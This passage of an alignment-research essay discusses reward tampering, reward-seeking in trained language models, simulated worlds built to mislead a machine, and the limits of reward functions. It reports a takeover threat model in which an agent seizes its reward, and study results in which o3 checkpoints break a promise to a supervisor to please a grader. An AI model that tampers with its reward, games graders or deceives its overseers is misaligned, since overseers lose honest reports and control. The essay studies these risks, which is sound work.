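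Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably take control of its reward and then use as many resources as it could to protect it, with catastrophic results for people. This conclusion rests on six assumptions. The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as a human, and it understands the value of testing them. It has no strong bias towards the goal its designers intended, and it loses little by testing. Some way of controlling the reward exists, and the agent can outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it. Cohen and colleagues argue that approximate solutions to assistance games fail similarly, since a machine could interfere with the evidence it receives about what the person wants.

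The assumption about bias is the easiest to dispute. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations preceded it, which needn't include any desire for reward. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of an AI that grabs trash whenever it recognises some in the centre of its view. Training can strengthen that pattern without giving the AI a concept of reward. Both sides could be right about different machines, because Cohen and colleagues analyse agents that plan to achieve a learned goal, while Turner describes what reinforcement learning does to a network.

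Derived objectives are vulnerable to tampering if the machine reads its score from an instrument, such as a meter that measures its energy use. An objective defined over the machine's world model is safer in this respect. A robot that tries to increase Ana's power has no reason to tamper with its own camera, because its world model would show that she was no freer than before.

### Whether trained models pursue reward

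The CoastRunners boat that circled for points exploited its reward function without knowing that it had one. A language model, by contrast, might find a way to cheat on a programming test, predict that a grader would catch it, and solve the problem properly for that reason alone. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses cases like these to distinguish reward hacking, which means earning reward in unintended ways, from *reward-seeking*, which means working out what would earn reward and acting accordingly.

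A reward-seeker is hard to detect because it behaves exactly as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, address this by changing what a model believes graders and users prefer. They trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers. One copy learned, for instance, that OpenAI's automated grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, so they gave the models no AI behaviour to imitate.

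Let $q_1$ be the share of answers with double quotation marks from the copy that thinks the grader prefers them, and $q_2$ the share from the other copy. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the logarithms of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{q_1}{1-q_1}-\ln\frac{q_2}{1-q_2}$$

A positive value means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the users'. The method requires those preferences to conflict, because a model that learned only about the grader might reasonably infer that users wanted the same thing. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models trained to please a particular party, and it correctly identified that party on short Python tasks.

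They then tested checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor. The documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of whatever the grader rewarded.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
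|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. They showed that it would be honest if it thought the grader cared about honesty, whatever OpenAI's leadership wanted.

Across 14 coding evaluations, the checkpoints also increasingly followed the grader's coding style preferences, while their behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to exploit its tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

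This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but it doesn't establish how common it is in released models. The checkpoints had no safety training, the tests covered mostly coding, and unnoticed differences between the documents might have favoured one party. Meinke, one of the paper's authors, thinks that models now become reward-seeking "pretty convergently". But in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Whether a model becomes reward-seeking may depend on how much reinforcement learning it gets, or on how varied that training is.

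In theory, training in varied environments may favour a general strategy of pleasing the grader over specialised habits. Suppose each training step multiplies the influence of any strategy that earns reward by 1.1, and training has 200 steps. In a single environment, a specialised habit and the general strategy grow equally, so whichever started ahead stays ahead. If the steps are spread evenly over ten environments, each specialised habit grows only during its own 20 steps, by a factor of about 7. The general strategy grows during all 200, by a factor of about 190 million, so it could start a million times weaker than each habit and still finish about 28 times stronger.

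Real training is much messier, but *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it prevails. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. They report testing the framework on several training pipelines.

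Reward-seeking is also a problem for derived objectives if developers instil them by reinforcement learning. A language model trained to increase human power would get its reward from a program that estimates human power, and it might learn to raise that estimate rather than human power itself. The usual remedy is to add training cases where the proxy and the real goal diverge. This may not work, because a reward-seeker that correctly predicts how it will be graded will behave well in those cases too. Only a machine that takes the objective directly as an input avoids the problem, and nobody knows how to build a capable machine of that kind.

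### Simulated worlds built to mislead the machine

Such a machine would have to decide which universe it is in before it could apply a formal pointer. QACI, for instance, uses a simplicity prior to do this. In *What Does the Universal Prior Actually Look Like?* (2016), Christiano argued that such a prior may favour universes whose inhabitants are trying to manipulate the machine.

Some very short programs describe universes with vast computing power, where intelligent life could evolve. The inhabitants might work out that machines elsewhere use a simplicity prior to make important decisions. They could then simulate one of those machines' surroundings and write down what its camera should see. The hypothesis "run that universe and read what its inhabitants write" would predict the camera images as accurately as real physics does, until a false prediction would benefit the inhabitants.

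Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe our physics and another 300 to pick out the household robot's camera from everything else in the universe. The inhabitants would simulate only machines worth influencing, so their hypothesis might need fewer bits to pick out this camera. If it were 20 bits shorter overall than ours, it would get about a million times as much weight. The robot's past observations couldn't correct this, because both hypotheses predict them equally well.

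A robot that gives enough weight to the hypothesis that an adversary controls the whole world will act on it, even if no such adversary exists. One reader of Kosoy's work objected that there is no point in worrying about such an adversary because no safety plan could survive one, but that applies only to a real adversary.

Formal pointers are especially vulnerable because a false hypothesis about the universe also changes the objective. In QACI, the Ana who answers the question could be a character the inhabitants wrote. The large observation files don't prevent this, since an accurate simulation would contain copies of them. An agent using PreDCA might identify the inhabitants as the people who built the robot and start serving them.

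Kosoy's original defence was PreDCA's filter for hostile minds. She now hopes to rely instead on her conjecture that the robot and Ana will reach similar conclusions from shared evidence. If each can see what the other sees, a simulation good enough to fool the robot indefinitely must contain a detailed Ana, who would have as much reason as the robot to believe in it. This is plausible, but a crude imitation of Ana might be enough to fool the robot. A proof might also require the robot and Ana to share goals already, which would make the argument circular.

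Another possible defence is to penalise programs that take a long time to run, since simulating a civilisation is slow. But simulating our own universe is slow too, so the penalty could also count against the true hypothesis. Also, a real machine can't check every hypothesis, so it has to search with shortcuts, and something with its own aims might emerge inside the search. Kosoy replies that she would use only an algorithm that provably, or at least conjecturally, converges on the correct hypothesis, but she doesn't have one yet for a machine of this kind.

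Current language models are much less exposed, because their training doesn't search through all possible universes. They can still act on a suspicion that their situation is staged. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in a prompt, some models treated it as a trap and sided with users or OpenAI's leadership because they expected that choice to score well.

### What a reward function can express

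Even a machine with a perfect world model and no incentive to tamper with anything can only pursue an objective its designers can express. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov* reward, which depends on the current state and action but not on anything earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) shows that there are simple tasks that no Markov reward can capture.

Suppose the household robot goes back and forth between the hall and the kitchen all day, and in each room it can keep to the left or the right. Ana doesn't mind which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side in both rooms so that she knows where to expect it. Let $h_L$ and $h_R$ be the total reward it would earn in the hall from always keeping left or always keeping right there, and let $k_L$ and $k_R$ be the same for the kitchen. Then

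$$(h_L+k_L)+(h_R+k_R)=(h_L+k_R)+(h_R+k_L)$$

The left side adds up the scores of the two policies Ana likes, and the right side adds up the scores of the two she dislikes. If both policies she likes scored higher than both she dislikes, the left side would be larger. But the two sides are always equal, so no choice of rewards can express what she wants.

The designers can fix this by having the robot's description of the current state include which side it last used. But in general, they have to know in advance which parts of the past matter. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task in a known environment, or reports that none exists.

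Michael Bowling and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a set of preferences is equivalent to maximising a total of rewards. The preferences have to satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, which require, among other things, that they rank every pair of outcomes and contain no cycles. They also have to satisfy a condition about time. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, then for any first step $t$ and any two futures $A$ and $B$, the condition is

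$$\tfrac12(t\text{ then }A)+\tfrac12 B\ \sim\ \tfrac12(t\text{ then }B)+\tfrac12 A$$

where $\sim$ means that the two gambles are equally good. In other words, the first step has to add the same value whatever comes after it.

Suppose $t$ is giving the cat a meal, $A$ is a day with two more meals and $B$ is a day with one more. The gamble on the left gives the cat either three meals or one. The gamble on the right gives it two meals for certain. Anyone who wants the cat to have exactly two meals prefers the right-hand gamble, and that preference breaks the condition.

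These limits apply to learned objectives as much as derived ones. A reward model that scores complete answers can account for word order, but it still ranks every pair of answers. It therefore can't represent Eckersley's cycles, or the deliberate gaps in preference that are meant to make an agent accept shutdown. Formal pointers that score whole histories or single actions avoid the Markov restriction in the same way, but they also rank every pair. The human-power objective fits the standard form poorly because how much Ana can do from a given state depends on what the robot will do next. The designers can't assign that state a fixed reward until they know the robot's policy.
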